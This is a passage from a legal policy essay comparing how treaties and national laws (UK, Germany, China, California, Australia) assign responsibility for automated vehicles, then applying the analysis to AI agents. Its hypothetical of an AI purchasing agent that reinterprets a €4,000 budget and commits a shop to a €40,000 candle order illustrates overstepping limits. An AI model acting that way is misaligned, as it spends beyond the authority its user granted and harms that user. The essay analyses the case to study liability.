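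This approach is attractive because a vintage car, a car with cruise control and a robotaxi would all have to behave the same way on the same road, but it would require a lot of redrafting. Vellinga counts more than 140 uses of "driver" in the articles of the Vienna Convention, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Whose in charge here?* (2015) counts 174, including plurals. The 1949 convention would need similar redrafting.

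A more serious difficulty is that the analogy does not help choose the responsible person. An aircraft has a commander who has authority over the flight and may depart from the rules when safety makes that absolutely necessary. The autopilots that Vellinga discusses also need some supervision, so it is reasonable to hold a trained professional to account for what the autopilots do. A commuter in an automated car has no such training or authority, and an empty car has nobody on board. Vellinga mentions the manufacturer, the software company, the owner and the user as candidates, perhaps several together, and leaves the choice to further discussion.

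In the van case, this approach easily establishes the breach but does not identify who is responsible for it. If legislators name the manufacturer, the result is clear and does not depend on what a court thinks the manufacturer knew. They would still have to decide whether an unforeseeable error is an excuse. Vellinga stresses that responsibility in the aviation sense does not by itself establish liability, because national law may add further conditions. A careful owner could also dispute whether there was "neglect" under the ship regulations.

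### The system as the driver

Belgium and Sweden tried a simpler solution. As reported in June 2015, they wanted to extend the definition of a driver to any vehicle system with "full control over the vehicle from departure until arrival". They had sent the Global Forum a paper on the driver's role that March (GlobalAutoRegs, *Autonomous Driving*, 2015), and in July they formally proposed amending Article 8 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Working Party on Road Traffic Safety*, 2015).

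The argument starts from the traffic rules, most of which describe how a vehicle should behave, for instance by keeping its distance and respecting speed limits. A system that drives can do this, so the treaty can count it as the driver and apply the existing rules to it. The human in the front seat is then free to do something else.

Each step is plausible, but the argument leaves out the consequence that normally follows from breaking a duty. Software would not have to bear one. GlobalAutoRegs' commentator noticed the problem at the time, called it "a whole other subject" and said that manufacturer liability came to mind. The phrase "from departure until arrival" was also too strict for a motorway system that hands control back halfway through the trip.

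Vellinga considers a looser version, in which "driver" means different things in different rules. It could include software in the rule on overtaking but still mean a human in the rule on driving permits. The parties would first have to change or delete the treaty's definition. They could then record the new meanings in an agreement among themselves, which would be easier to adjust than the treaty. But a national legislator might find it hard to know which meaning applied in which rule, and it would still be undecided who answers for a system that breaks a rule.

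Smith's *Backseat Driving* reports that an early draft of Nevada's rules gave "the autonomous technology" all the rights and duties of a driver, except those that by their nature could not apply. A later draft gave them to a human. Under the early draft, the driver in the van case would have been the technology, which would certainly have committed an offence but could not have been made to do anything about it.

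The 2016 American letter, which defenders of this approach could cite, also treated the system as the driver. It worked because other rules already bound the manufacturer. Belgium and Sweden later moved away from this approach and sponsored the 2020 proposal for Article 34bis, published by UNECE, which made it unnecessary to call the system a driver.

### The start button as a control

A fully automated car may have no pedals or steering wheel, but it will have some kind of start button. Vellinga sets out how that button could make the user the driver:

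1. A driver is a human who influences a vehicle's speed and direction by operating its controls.
2. The start button is a control, because pressing it lets the system use all the others.
3. The user presses the button and chooses the destination.
4. The user is therefore the driver.

The parties need not amend the conventions if they treat them as "living instruments", texts whose meaning can develop with circumstances, and interpret "control" broadly.

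The second premise is the weak one. The handbrake counted because pulling it immediately slowed the car, whereas pressing a start button affects the speed only at the beginning. The German definition supports the argument better, since it includes a person who starts to set the vehicle in motion. That could make the commuter the driver while the car pulled away from the kerb, but not necessarily twenty minutes later when it overtook the van.

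Nevada's later draft avoided this difficulty by deeming whoever "causes the autonomous vehicle to engage" to be its driver, whether or not that person was in the car. That person would need a special endorsement on their licence. Smith asked what it means to cause the vehicle to engage, whether whoever does so must be human, and whether an agency may deem someone the driver of a vehicle that by statute drives itself. The first question matters more now that robotaxi companies' software can dispatch cars without anyone pressing a button.

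Treating the user as the driver would also impose rules that no longer serve a purpose. Drivers must be fit to drive and hold a permit, so a blind or drunk person could not lawfully use the kind of car that would help them most. Smith (2017) warned more generally in *Select Legal Considerations for Shared Automated Driving* that calling a person the "driver" when they may be absent or unable to drive could confuse other obligations and liabilities.

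The main objection to making the commuter answer for the system's driving is that it is unfair. A conventional driver answers for overtaking at a crossing because that driver decided to overtake, and the commuter made no such decision. Vellinga considers the reply that a user who presses the button knowingly lets the system drive and so agrees to the way it drives. She doubts whether this is enough, and leaves it to the parties to decide.

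In the van case, the commuter's agreement counts for little because it could not have been informed. Even the engineers did not know how the car treated open van doors. A fine would not achieve much either, since the commuter's only possible precaution was to travel some other way. There is a better case for making users or owners contribute to compensation, because they benefit from the car and can insure it, but that does not require pretending that they were driving. One could also argue that someone who gives an AI agent a goal and lets it run has consented to what it does, but this argument has the same weakness when the agent does something its user had no reason to expect.

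### Attributing the system's acts to the manufacturer

Vellinga prefers a solution from Dutch law called *functioneel daderschap*, or functional perpetration, under which a person or company can commit an offence through someone else's physical act. Sanders (2023), in *De functioneel dader als overtreder in het bestuursrecht*, quotes a textbook example in which a bakery owner counts as having baked the bread without leaving the desk.

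The doctrine depends on attribution, which means treating the conduct of one person or system as the conduct of another for legal purposes. Dutch courts have used attribution in several fields. In a 1979 civil case, the Supreme Court treated an alderman's statements about who was liable for a primary school's collapsed roof as the municipality's own conduct. In criminal law, a 1954 decision held that an individual can answer for someone else's act if the individual had the power to decide whether it took place and accepted that it would.

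The leading decision on companies dates from 2003 and concerned slurry, or liquid manure. A company that managed farmland had been found guilty on appeal of the unlawful use of manure there. It replied that it did not own the land and had given nobody permission to spread anything. The Supreme Court used the case to explain when an offence counts as a company's own. The test is whether it is reasonable to attribute the conduct to the company, which in principle it is if the conduct took place within the company's "sphere". That may be so in one or more of these circumstances:

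- Someone who works for the company, as an employee or on some other basis, did the act.
- The act fits the company's normal business.
- The company benefited from the act in its business.
- The company had the power to decide whether the act would take place, and it accepted this or similar conduct. Failing to take reasonable care to prevent the act also counts as acceptance.

van Gelder and Ryngaert, in *Dutch Report on Prosecuting Corporations for Violations of International Criminal Law*, explain that a court need not find all four, and may add more specific ones. They also point out that the test settles only whether the company committed the act. For serious offences the prosecution must separately prove intent, recklessness or gross negligence, which it can do from an employee's state of mind or from the way the company organises and manages itself. For lighter offences, proof of the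 act is generally enough.

Vellinga's argument for applying this to cars runs as follows:

1. The automated driving system performs the driving task.
2. The law may treat an act as a company's own if the company had power over it and accepted it.
3. The manufacturer has that power, because its hardware and software determine how the car responds to traffic.
4. It accepts the car's behaviour by putting the car on the market "with all its flaws".
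5. The system's driving is therefore the manufacturer's driving, and the manufacturer is a kind of vicarious driver.

The power premise is the strongest part. Dutch administrative law shows what goes wrong without it. The Council of State, a high administrative court, long used a vaguer test of attribution, under which a company could have to answer for what the fire brigade did while putting out a fire on its premises. Critics objected that the company had hardly any say in how firefighters work. On 31 May 2023 the court adopted the Supreme Court's criteria, although Sanders doubts that outcomes will change much. A carmaker has far more say over its software than the company had over the fire brigade.

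The doctrine has to be extended somewhat to cover automated cars. It developed around people who act for companies, and software is not "someone" who works for a manufacturer. After a sale, the car also serves its owner's purposes more than the manufacturer's. The doctrine fits much better when the manufacturer runs the car as a robotaxi business, because each trip is part of the manufacturer's normal operations and earns it money.

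Acceptance is even harder to establish when nobody foresaw the error. Vellinga argues that a manufacturer also accepts the conduct of self-learning software, since it chose to equip the car with such software and knowingly put it into circulation. But a manufacturer can accept that a car will make some mistakes without accepting this particular one. The engineers would have corrected the software at once if they had known how it treated open van doors. If they had also tested it as thoroughly as anyone could reasonably ask, the manufacturer took reasonable care. "Acceptance" then means little more than having sold the car, and the doctrine has become liability without fault.

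There are two fair replies. First, the criterion refers to "this or similar conduct", and unsafe overtaking near a crossing is a familiar kind of error even if nobody could have predicted this cause. The strength of this reply depends on how broadly the court describes the error. Second, the four circumstances are alternatives, so a court could rely on normal business and benefit without finding acceptance. If the van case happens again, acceptance is easy to find, because a manufacturer that learned of the first crash and left the same software running in ten thousand other cars has accepted the next one in any ordinary sense.

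Dutch administrative law also requires blame for some consequences but not others. Sanders explains that an authority may order someone to end or repair an unlawful situation without showing that they were to blame, but may impose a punishment such as an administrative fine only if they were. For example, a farmer whose barn burns down after a lightning strike has to clean up the asbestos that the fire spreads. By the same reasoning, an authority could order the manufacturer to correct its software after the first crash and fine it only if it had been careless. This seems a better response to an unforeseen error than deciding only whether the manufacturer was "the driver".

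### Innovation and unfamiliar legal systems

One objection Vellinga raises to her own proposal is that manufacturers facing heavy fines or the loss of their type approval might hesitate to introduce new technology, including technology that would make roads safer. She replies that the same pressure encourages them to sell only cars that they have tried and tested. The objection is stronger against withdrawing approval than against fines. A fine for one bad manoeuvre costs a carmaker little, but a withdrawal may affect every car of that type, some of which may be safer than the human drivers who would replace them. Moving the burden to users would place it on people who cannot improve the software, and some of them would stop buying the cars.

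The other objection is that many parties to the conventions have no such doctrine and may find it hard to fit into their own law. They can get the same result without it by legislating that a named company answers for the system's driving. This is sensible, but it gives up one of the advantages Vellinga claims, that courts could reach the result with only a minimal change to the treaties.

Even the minimal change would be hard to make, because Vellinga would delete the definition of "driver" from both conventions, and the 1949 convention is practically impossible to amend. This has mattered less since 2022 for parties to the Vienna Convention, which can permit automated driving without changing who counts as a driver and make the manufacturer responsible in national law. Her ranking of the four proposals rested partly on how much treaty text each would change, and for them that reason now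 carries less weight. Her stronger point, that responsibility should go to whoever has the most influence over the driving, still stands.

### Companies that drive through their systems

Smith reaches a similar result by different reasoning. Vellinga attributes the system's acts to a company, whereas Smith suggests that the acts may be the company's own, because it goes on supervising and updating the system after the sale. In this sense, he writes, automated vehicles "will be driven by their companies". This also answers the objection about timing, since a company that monitors its fleet every day is still making choices after the car leaves the factory.

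Smith had already tried to write the idea into law. His model text of 2012 expanded the definition of "driver" to include the company that developed the automated driving system, so that the company would have the duty to obey traffic law. This led to many absurdities, because a traffic code assumes throughout that a driver has a body and sits somewhere. Smith needed rules of interpretation to deal with them, and later called his own wording "far too convoluted".

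Smith's idea does not match the treaty's description of the task, because dynamic control excludes work such as overnight software updates. It is better understood as a claim about who should answer, and that claim is persuasive. In the van case, it gives us reason to examine what the company was doing in the weeks before the crash. If its cars had been passing stopped vans too fast and sending back the recordings, the company could have discovered the error, and "nobody foresaw it" would be a much weaker defence.

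The claim is less persuasive when the company's involvement ends or when several companies are involved. A carmaker may buy the driving system from a supplier, leave the updates to that supplier and sell the car to a taxi firm that decides where it runs. Vellinga mostly treats the manufacturer of the car and the manufacturer of its driving system as one company. If they are separate companies, each partly controls how the car passes a stopped van, and each can say the other had more control. If the supplier goes bankrupt and another firm takes over the software, the company that trained it to ignore open van doors may no longer exist.

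## How national laws name an answerable party for automated driving

Legislatures have mostly tried to name the answerable party in advance, to avoid arguments over which company controlled a car. Either a company must take on the role before its cars may drive themselves on public roads, or a statute gives the role to whoever builds, imports or keeps the car.

The differences between these laws are easiest to see in a single case. A developer builds a driving system and installs it in cars bought from a carmaker. A taxi firm owns the cars and runs the service. Low sun dazzles a camera, the system mistakes a red light for a green one, and an empty taxi on its way to a fare knocks a woman off her bicycle and breaks her wrist. She has a green light and does nothing wrong, and nobody at any of the companies foresaw the error. The authorities have to decide whom to penalise, the cyclist needs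 compensation, and somebody has to correct the software in the rest of the fleet.

Of the five countries compared here, only the United Kingdom and Germany are parties to the Vienna Convention, so their laws also serve as the legislation on vehicle operation that Article 34bis requires.

### The authorised self-driving entity in the United Kingdom

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* contains the most detailed answer, although most of it is not yet in force. A vehicle passes the Act's "self-driving test" if it is designed to travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously when equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention".

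That last condition deals with supervised hands-free driving more directly than the treaty does. A car is not travelling autonomously if someone has to watch the road and be ready to take the wheel. The treaty leaves unclear whether equipment outside the vehicle counts, but under the Act a vehicle's "equipment" includes external electronic equipment that interacts with equipment inside it, so a car steered by software in a distant data centre can pass the test.

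"Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard. The transport secretary must judge this against a statement of principles, which needs Parliament's approval and must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic rules. Both depend on the place and the circumstances, so a car that passes on a motorway may fail in a city centre. If a car passes, the transport secretary can authorise that vehicle or the whole type. The authorisation must specify where each self-driving feature may operate and how people switch it on and off.

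Every authorisation must have an *authorised self-driving entity* at all times, and a public register must name it. The entity has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test. Any company, not just a manufacturer, can take on the role if it has a good reputation, sound finances and the necessary competence. In the taxi case the developer is the natural candidate because it can change the software, but the carmaker could volunteer instead. The two may still argue about who should reimburse whom, but the regulator does not have to wait for the outcome. If the entity went out of business and nobody replaced it, the vehicle could lose its authorisation because it would no longer meet one of the requirements.

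A vehicle "commits a traffic infraction" if, with its self-driving feature on, it does something that would be an offence if an individual were in control. The entity does not become the driver, and no court convicts it of the offence. In deciding whether an infraction occurred, the authorities must assume that they can prove nothing about the imaginary individual's state of mind. This excludes offences that require intention or knowledge, but not running a red light, which a motorist can do without meaning to. This avoids the difficulty over "acceptance" in the Dutch doctrine that Vellinga favoured.

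After an infraction, the transport secretary can send the entity three kinds of notice. A compliance notice requires it to take steps that make similar infractions less likely. A redress notice requires it to put right or compensate for the harm to road users, including "inconvenience or annoyance". A monetary penalty notice requires it to pay a sum up to a maximum that regulations will set, possibly as a share of turnover.

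The transport secretary can also vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation after a single infraction, even though the test for authorisation only requires the risk of infractions to be low. Any large fleet will eventually run a red light, so a company's right to operate will depend a good deal on official discretion, subject to appeal. That discretion also lets the regulator treat an isolated failure differently from one that recurs in particular conditions, such as on sunny evenings.

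Parliament reserved the heaviest criminal penalties on companies for hiding risks. A company that withholds safety information it had to provide, or gives false information, commits an offence unless it took all reasonable precautions. The individual it nominated as responsible for the information may also commit an offence. If the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone, the maximum sentence is 14 years. The developer in the taxi case would face notices for an unforeseen error, but its staff could face prison if they had found the error earlier and concealed it.

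### The user-in-charge and the licensed operator

Some self-driving features need a person in the car who can take over. The Act calls this person the *user-in-charge*, meaning someone who is in a position to control the vehicle but is not controlling it while the feature is on. The user-in-charge still counts as the driver under other legislation, but is immune from offences that arise from the way the vehicle drives. If the car speeds while the user-in-charge is reading, that person has not committed a speeding offence. The immunity does not cover the person's condition or qualifications, so a user-in-charge who is drunk or has no licence can still be prosecuted.

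The immunity ends if the car issues a "transition demand" for the user-in-charge to take control and the time allowed runs out. Anyone who might lawfully be in charge, including people with disabilities, must be able to perceive the demand. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime and cope safely if nobody responds. If it fails to cope safely, the user-in-charge keeps the immunity for whatever results. Lawyers will still dispute the last seconds before a crash, but they can argue from a definite time, the end of the transition period.

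The immunity does not cover unpaid tolls, tampering with the car to make the feature work where it is not authorised, or parking offences after the user-in-charge has chosen to leave the car. A person who relies on the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that no transition period had expired. That may be hard without the car's data, which the company will often hold.

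An empty taxi has no user-in-charge, so its journeys need a *licensed no-user-in-charge operator*, which is responsible for detecting and responding to problems on the way. The operator must meet the same standards of reputation, finance and competence as the self-driving entity, and one company can hold both roles. The taxi firm might be the operator and the developer the self-driving entity. The operator would then have to answer for a taxi that stalls across a tram line unnoticed for an hour, while the entity would have to answer for one that runs a red light.

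The entity can remain answerable for an infraction even when the operator's mistake contributed to it. The transport secretary cannot send the entity a notice about an infraction that was "wholly caused" by the operator's failure to follow the licensing rules. Suppose those rules required the taxi firm to clean its cameras, and the dazzled camera was also dirty. The dirt would have been only part of the cause, so the developer would remain answerable for the infraction, and the taxi firm could receive a separate penalty for breaking the rules.

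A new offence covers the remaining case, in which someone uses a vehicle on the road with nobody in a position to control it. That person can go to prison for up to two years, unless an authorised feature is driving and a licensed operator is overseeing the journey. If the vehicle kills someone, the maximum sentence is life. A person who could not reasonably have known the facts has a defence.

### The insurer pays first

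Compensation comes mainly from an older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim. The cyclist would have to show that the taxi caused her injury, but not that anyone had been careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was legally at fault, such as the developer. The law firm CMS's guide, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, describes redress notices and the insurer's liability as the two ways of meeting road users' civil claims.

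The insurer can pay less if the victim was partly to blame. It cannot refuse to pay an injured stranger because the car's owner failed to install a safety-critical update, so the cyclist does not have to argue about how the car's software was maintained. The insurer may be able to recover its payment from a policyholder who knew about the update.

### Which parts of the UK legislation are in force

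Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) confirms that the 2018 Act is in force. But the Act covers only vehicles that the government recognises as able to drive themselves. The original method was a government list, which was still empty when Parliament decided in the 2024 Act to rely on authorisation instead.

The 2024 Act is taking effect in stages. According to the Act's explanatory notes, only Part 7, which covers general matters such as extent and the making of regulations, took effect when the Act became law in May 2024. Two changes to existing offences took effect on 1 January 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* explains that the offences of tampering with a vehicle and fitting unsuitable parts now cover software.

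Since 15 May 2026, companies have also been able to apply under Part 5 for permits to run automated passenger services such as robotaxis. The civil sanctions for breaking the permit rules did not take effect on that date, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. Restrictions on marketing cars as self-driving will apply from 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*.

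The rules that matter most for the taxi case do not yet apply. In June 2026 the official text marked all of Part 1 as not yet in force, along with the user-in-charge's immunity and the new offence. The government has been working on the details and plans to have the full system running in late 2027. Its call for evidence closed in March 2026 (JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*). Until Part 1 takes effect, a company may hold a permit to carry passengers, but there can be no authorised self-driving entity to receive a notice about a red light.

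### Germany's keeper, manufacturer and technical supervisor

Germany has legislated twice, once for cars with someone in the driver's seat and once for cars without.

Under Germany's 2017 changes to its Road Traffic Act, anyone who switches on a highly or fully automated driving function and uses it to control the car is a driver, even while not steering. The German parliament reached by statute the result that supporters of the start-button argument, which Vellinga examined, try to reach by interpretation. The driver may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take over when the system asks, or when it is obvious that conditions no longer suit the system. A driver accused of carelessness has to rely on this permission to look away, whereas a British user-in-charge would have an express immunity for the car's driving.

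The 2021 law allows cars to operate with no driver at all in approved areas. It divides the duties among three parties:

- The **manufacturer** applies to the Federal Motor Transport Authority for an operating permit. It must assess the risks, protect the car's electronics against attack and train the people who will work with it. The car must be able to obey by itself the traffic rules addressed to drivers.
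- The **keeper** is the person or company that uses the car on its own account and decides how it is used, which in the taxi case is the taxi firm. It must maintain the car's systems and make sure that someone carries out the technical supervisor's work.
- The **technical supervisor** is a human being who can switch the car off from a distance and approve a manoeuvre that it proposes, for example when it is stuck behind a broken-down lorry. The supervisor does not steer or watch every journey continuously.

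This law took effect a year before Article 34bis. It was probably easier to defend under the Vienna Convention as it then stood because a human could stop the car, although someone supervising several cars would hardly satisfy the strict reading of "driver".

Germany needed little new law on compensation. Since 1909, car keepers there have been liable for injuries from the operation of their cars, without proof of fault. The 2017 legislation doubled the maximum compensation for deaths and injuries in one accident to €10 million when an automated function causes them. The keeper must have insurance, and since 2021 it must also cover the technical supervisor. The cyclist can claim from the taxi firm's insurer straight away.

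It is much harder to say who would be punished for running the red light. The rule about stopping applies to road users, but the taxi has no driver, and being on duty does not by itself make the supervisor one. The authorities could act against the manufacturer, the keeper or the supervisor for neglecting their own duties, but if all three had met them, probably nobody would pay a fine. German criminal law applies only to individuals, so a prosecutor seeking a conviction for negligent injury would have to identify a particular person who had been careless.

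### China's draft traffic law

China's national legislature began work on a rewritten Road Traffic Safety Law on 25 August 2026, with a separate chapter on automated vehicles. The draft defines such a vehicle in nearly the same terms as the Vienna Convention. In the unofficial English translation *Draft Revision*, Article 95 covers a vehicle that continuously performs "all dynamic driving tasks" under its design operating conditions, which amount to an operational design domain.

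A car whose automated function is off, or which only assists its driver, stays under the ordinary rules. Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026) reports that Level 2 assistance had reached 70.5 per cent of passenger vehicles, while the first Level 3 cars were operating only in designated areas. For most Chinese motorists, therefore, the draft would not change who is penalised for a traffic violation.

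When an automated function is active, Article 97 directs the authorities to the manufacturer or importer. English versions tend to say that the company must "handle" the violation, which makes this sound like an administrative task. *道路交通安全法拟修订，自动驾驶汽车道路交通安全制度将写入法律* (Wu, 2026), a Beijing News article on the draft, gives the Chinese phrase as *jieshou chuli*. This means that the company submits to being dealt with by the authorities, as a motorist does after a speed camera records an offence. If the company believes that the violation had nothing to do with the automated function, it has to prove this.

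The law professor Zheng Zhifeng defended the change in an interview with the China Youth Daily. He argued that the existing rules are based on a driver, manual driving and the driver's fault, so it makes little sense to look for a driver to blame when the system was driving (Liu, 2026, *道路交通安全法首次大修 为自动驾驶划定安全红线*). He also thought the rule would reassure buyers.

The size of the penalty is unclear. Article 130 fines drivers, owners and managers of vehicles 50 to 200 yuan, or up to 500 in serious cases. It does not mention manufacturers, and Article 103 leaves the details of handling violations to the public security ministry and other departments. If a manufacturer paid the same ordinary fine as a motorist, the red light would cost it less than 30 US dollars. Article 101 is a more serious threat, because the authorities could order a manufacturer to suspend a risky system or recall the cars.

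Compensation has separate rules. Under Article 91, compulsory insurance pays first, and the "motor vehicle party" owes a blameless cyclist the rest. That party would presumably be the taxi firm, since the article does not name the manufacturer. Article 93 makes manufacturers and sellers liable if a defective product caused the crash. The State Council still has to write the insurance rules for automated cars.

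The rule for manufacturers was almost certainly still a draft in early December 2026. Public comments on the draft law closed on 26 September, according to MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026). Xinhua's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议在京闭幕* (2026), the official account of the legislature's Standing Committee session that ended on 6 November, lists several new laws and a revised water law, but no traffic law. The committee also amended fifteen laws in one decision, and the account does not name most of them, but a rewrite of 170 articles is unlikely to have passed that way.

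### California's notices and Australia's proposal

California had driverless taxis before its police could ticket them. In September 2025 officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but had no driver to cite. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets the police issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The company must pass the notice on to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which grants the permits for driverless cars and can suspend or revoke them.

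A notice carries no fine, but a series of them gives the department reason to investigate. Notices are therefore a weak punishment for running one red light but a useful way to identify a fleet that keeps doing so. California also defines "manufacturer" to include a company that installs automated technology in a car built by another company, so in the taxi case the notice would go to the developer rather than the carmaker.

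California requires manufacturers to show that they can pay up to $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. But it has no equivalent of the British rule that the insurer pays regardless of fault, so the cyclist would have to bring a claim for negligence or a defective product, or settle with the companies. A company whose car has plainly run a red light has good reason to settle quickly to protect its permit.

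Australia's proposed law resembles the British one. Transport ministers agreed on the outline in 2022. An *automated driving system entity*, a corporation with a presence in Australia, would have to certify that its system is safe before it reached the market, and would be responsible for the system's compliance with traffic rules. It would also have to keep the system safe so far as reasonably practicable, and its senior managers would have their own duties. A national regulator could issue notices and suspend or cancel the entity's approval. Injured people would claim through the states' existing motor injury schemes, some of which pay without proof of fault.

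### The red light under each law

The table's entries for the United Kingdom and Australia apply where the developer has taken on the role of entity. The United Kingdom entry describes the British Act as it will work once Part 1 is in force.

| Law | Who is penalised | Who compensates the cyclist | Who must fix the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The developer, by monetary penalty notice | The taxi's insurer | The developer, by compliance notice |
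| Germany | Probably nobody, unless someone neglected their own duties | The taxi firm as keeper, through its insurer | The manufacturer, which may otherwise lose its operating permit |
| China (draft) | The manufacturer or importer | The compulsory insurer, then probably the taxi firm | The manufacturer or importer, if the authorities order a suspension or recall |
| California | The developer receives a notice, but no automatic fine | The developer or taxi firm, after a claim or settlement | The developer, which may otherwise lose its permit |
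| Australia (proposed) | The developer | The state injury scheme | The developer |

"Manufacturer" is the least certain word in the table. China's draft requires a "motor vehicle manufacturing enterprise" to apply for permission to produce an automated car. That may well be the carmaker, even though the developer wrote the software that misread the light. The carmaker would then be penalized and have to rely on its contract with the developer to get the error corrected. The British approach handles this better, because the companies can put forward whichever of them can do the work and the government can check that the chosen company is fit to do it.

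The cyclist is best off in the United Kingdom and Germany, where she does not need to know anything about the software. Her position is weakest in California, at least on paper. For other road users, the last column matters more than the middle one, because every taxi that runs the same software has the same error, and fining the developer does not remove it. The German gap over fines is therefore less serious than it looks, as long as the authority uses its power over the permit.

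### What the laws share

All five laws identify a company before anything goes wrong. They can do so because a car needs approval or certification, a registration and a number plate before it can lawfully use the road, so a police officer can trace it even with nobody to question. The British entity must also give the government a postal and an electronic address for notices. Identifying a company in advance is the feature that has attracted lawyers who propose copying the British Act for AI agents.

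The named company answers only for the automated function's driving, so its responsibility depends on whether the function was on. The approval also limits where and when the function may operate. Legislators could judge this driving by existing traffic law instead of writing a new code of conduct for machines. Traffic law already defines a red-light offence, for example, and the test under the British Act is whether a human would have committed one. The arrangement still depends on good records, because if nobody can establish whether the function was on, it may again be unclear whether the company or the person in the seat is answerable.

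The authorities can also withdraw permission to operate. In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it said the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise stopped its driverless services nationwide within days, and General Motors gave up the robotaxi business the following year. A fine for a traffic offence would not have had that effect. But a regulator may hesitate to use this power once a city relies on the service.

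Insurance, or some other proof of funds, allows victims to be paid before anyone knows what went wrong. Motor insurance was already compulsory in most countries, so legislators could extend it to automated cars without creating a new market. Unlike the cyclist, the insurer that pays her has the money and the motive to find out why the taxi misread the light. The British Act allows the government to make self-driving entities share data with insurers, who would otherwise struggle to prove that the software was at fault.

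## Applying the definition to an AI agent, element by element

National laws can make a company answer for an automated car because police and courts can usually tell whether the system was driving. AI agents would need a definition that does the same work. The wording below is only an illustration. It comes from no law or published proposal and keeps as close to the treaty as possible:

> An automated agent system is hardware and software that together carry out all the real-time operational and tactical functions of a delegated task on a sustained basis.

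Most of the definition's words also fit an AI agent. "Hardware and software" still distinguishes the machine from the people around it. "Real-time" would mean while the task is under way, which excludes earlier training. "Sustained" would exclude a single suggested line of code, and many agents already meet this requirement. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reported in early 2026 that top users let the agent work for more than forty minutes at a time.

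The main change is to the definition's final words. The treaty covers the functions required to "move the vehicle", which is much the same activity in every car, whereas a task delegated to an AI agent can be whatever the user asks for.

### The €40,000 order

Suppose the owner of a small gift shop tells an AI purchasing agent to restock whatever is running low, with a budget of €4,000 for this month. One company trained the model, built the agent and sells it, so there is only one provider. The agent reads the sales records and finds that scented candles have nearly run out. It finds a wholesaler that gives a large discount on orders of €40,000 or more, with payment due in sixty days. Because the shop won't have to pay this month, the agent treats the order as within budget and buys 10,000 candles for €40,000. The shop sells about 600 a year, and the wholesaler refuses to take the candles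 back.

The table sorts the steps into the three layers engineers use to describe driving. For an AI agent, the strategic layer is choosing the goal and its limits, the tactical layer is choosing how to reach it, and the operational layer is carrying out those choices through websites and forms.

| Step | Layer | Who performed it |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to restock and to spend at most €4,000 this month | Strategic | The owner |
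| Deciding that the budget covers only money that leaves the account this month | Unclear | The agent |
| Deciding to buy for many years ahead | Unclear | The agent |
| Choosing the candles, the wholesaler and the credit terms | Tactical | The agent |
| Checking whether the shop could ever sell the candles | Tactical | Nobody |
| Filling in the order form and submitting it | Operational | The agent |

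The two decisions that ruined the shop are the hardest to classify. Tan (2026) offers a test in *Defining AI-Native Systems*, a paper about AI that rewrites computer systems. One decision "dominates" another if it determines the options, the information or the criteria for the other. By that test, the reading of the budget was strategic, because it determined whether a €40,000 order was possible. Tan also compares such systems with self-driving cars and says that "the passenger still picks the destination". The shop owner did set a goal, but described it so briefly that the agent had to supply the rest.

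People also give each other incomplete instructions. If a passenger asks for "the station" in a city that has two, the taxi driver will ask which one. But that request has only two possible meanings, whereas "restock within a budget" leaves open how much, for how long, from whom and on what terms.

AI researchers already use the same three layers in another way. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) explain in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that an AI system can plan in a hierarchy, with broad goals at the strategic level, intermediate subgoals at the tactical level and sequences of actions at the operational level. One system can do all three, so a legal definition that left out the strategic layer would leave out part of what an agent does.

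The treaty can leave out strategic decisions, such as the choice of destination, because they seldom cause road crashes. A robotaxi that drives to the wrong address wastes a trip. The purchasing agent made a similar kind of mistake, but it cost the owner €40,000. Under the illustrative definition, the provider could argue that the decision was strategic and so belonged to the owner, even though the owner never made it. A better draft would treat every decision that the user did not make as the agent's. That rule is workable, but it no longer depends on the three layers, and it requires a record of what the user decided.

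### Interface's scale of autonomy

The closest published proposal to this idea is *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief that the Berlin think tank Interface produced with the Ada Lovelace Institute. It starts from the British legislation, sorts AI agents into five levels and suggests who should be liable at each. The brief's idea first appeared in a 2024 workshop paper with the same main title, by Smakman, Soder and colleagues.

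Interface places an agent on the scale according to how wide its range of functions is, who decides when it acts and how it does the task, and how freely it can access outside tools and websites.

| Level | What the agent does | Who is mainly liable | Strict liability, without proof of carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A few narrow tasks under substantial oversight | The user | Unlikely to be justified |
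| 3 | More of the decision-making, with the user still in charge | The user, perhaps with some shift towards developers | Unlikely to be justified |
| 4 | Broad, open-ended goals, possibly with checks such as sign-off for payments | Increasingly the developers | Depends on how far the checks reduce the risk |
| 5 | Major tasks with open access and minimal human input | The developers, though the user keeps some duties | Possibly justified |

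The brief is inconsistent about Level 3. In its summary, responsibility begins to shift away from users at Levels 3 and 4, but in the main text users remain responsible up to Level 3 and the shift comes at Levels 4 and 5. An agent that needs its user's approval for payments could easily fall at that boundary, so the inconsistency might determine who is responsible in a real case.

The scale is meant to help courts apply the law of negligence, under which people must pay for harm that they caused by failing to take reasonable care. Interface deals with the main elements of such a claim as follows:

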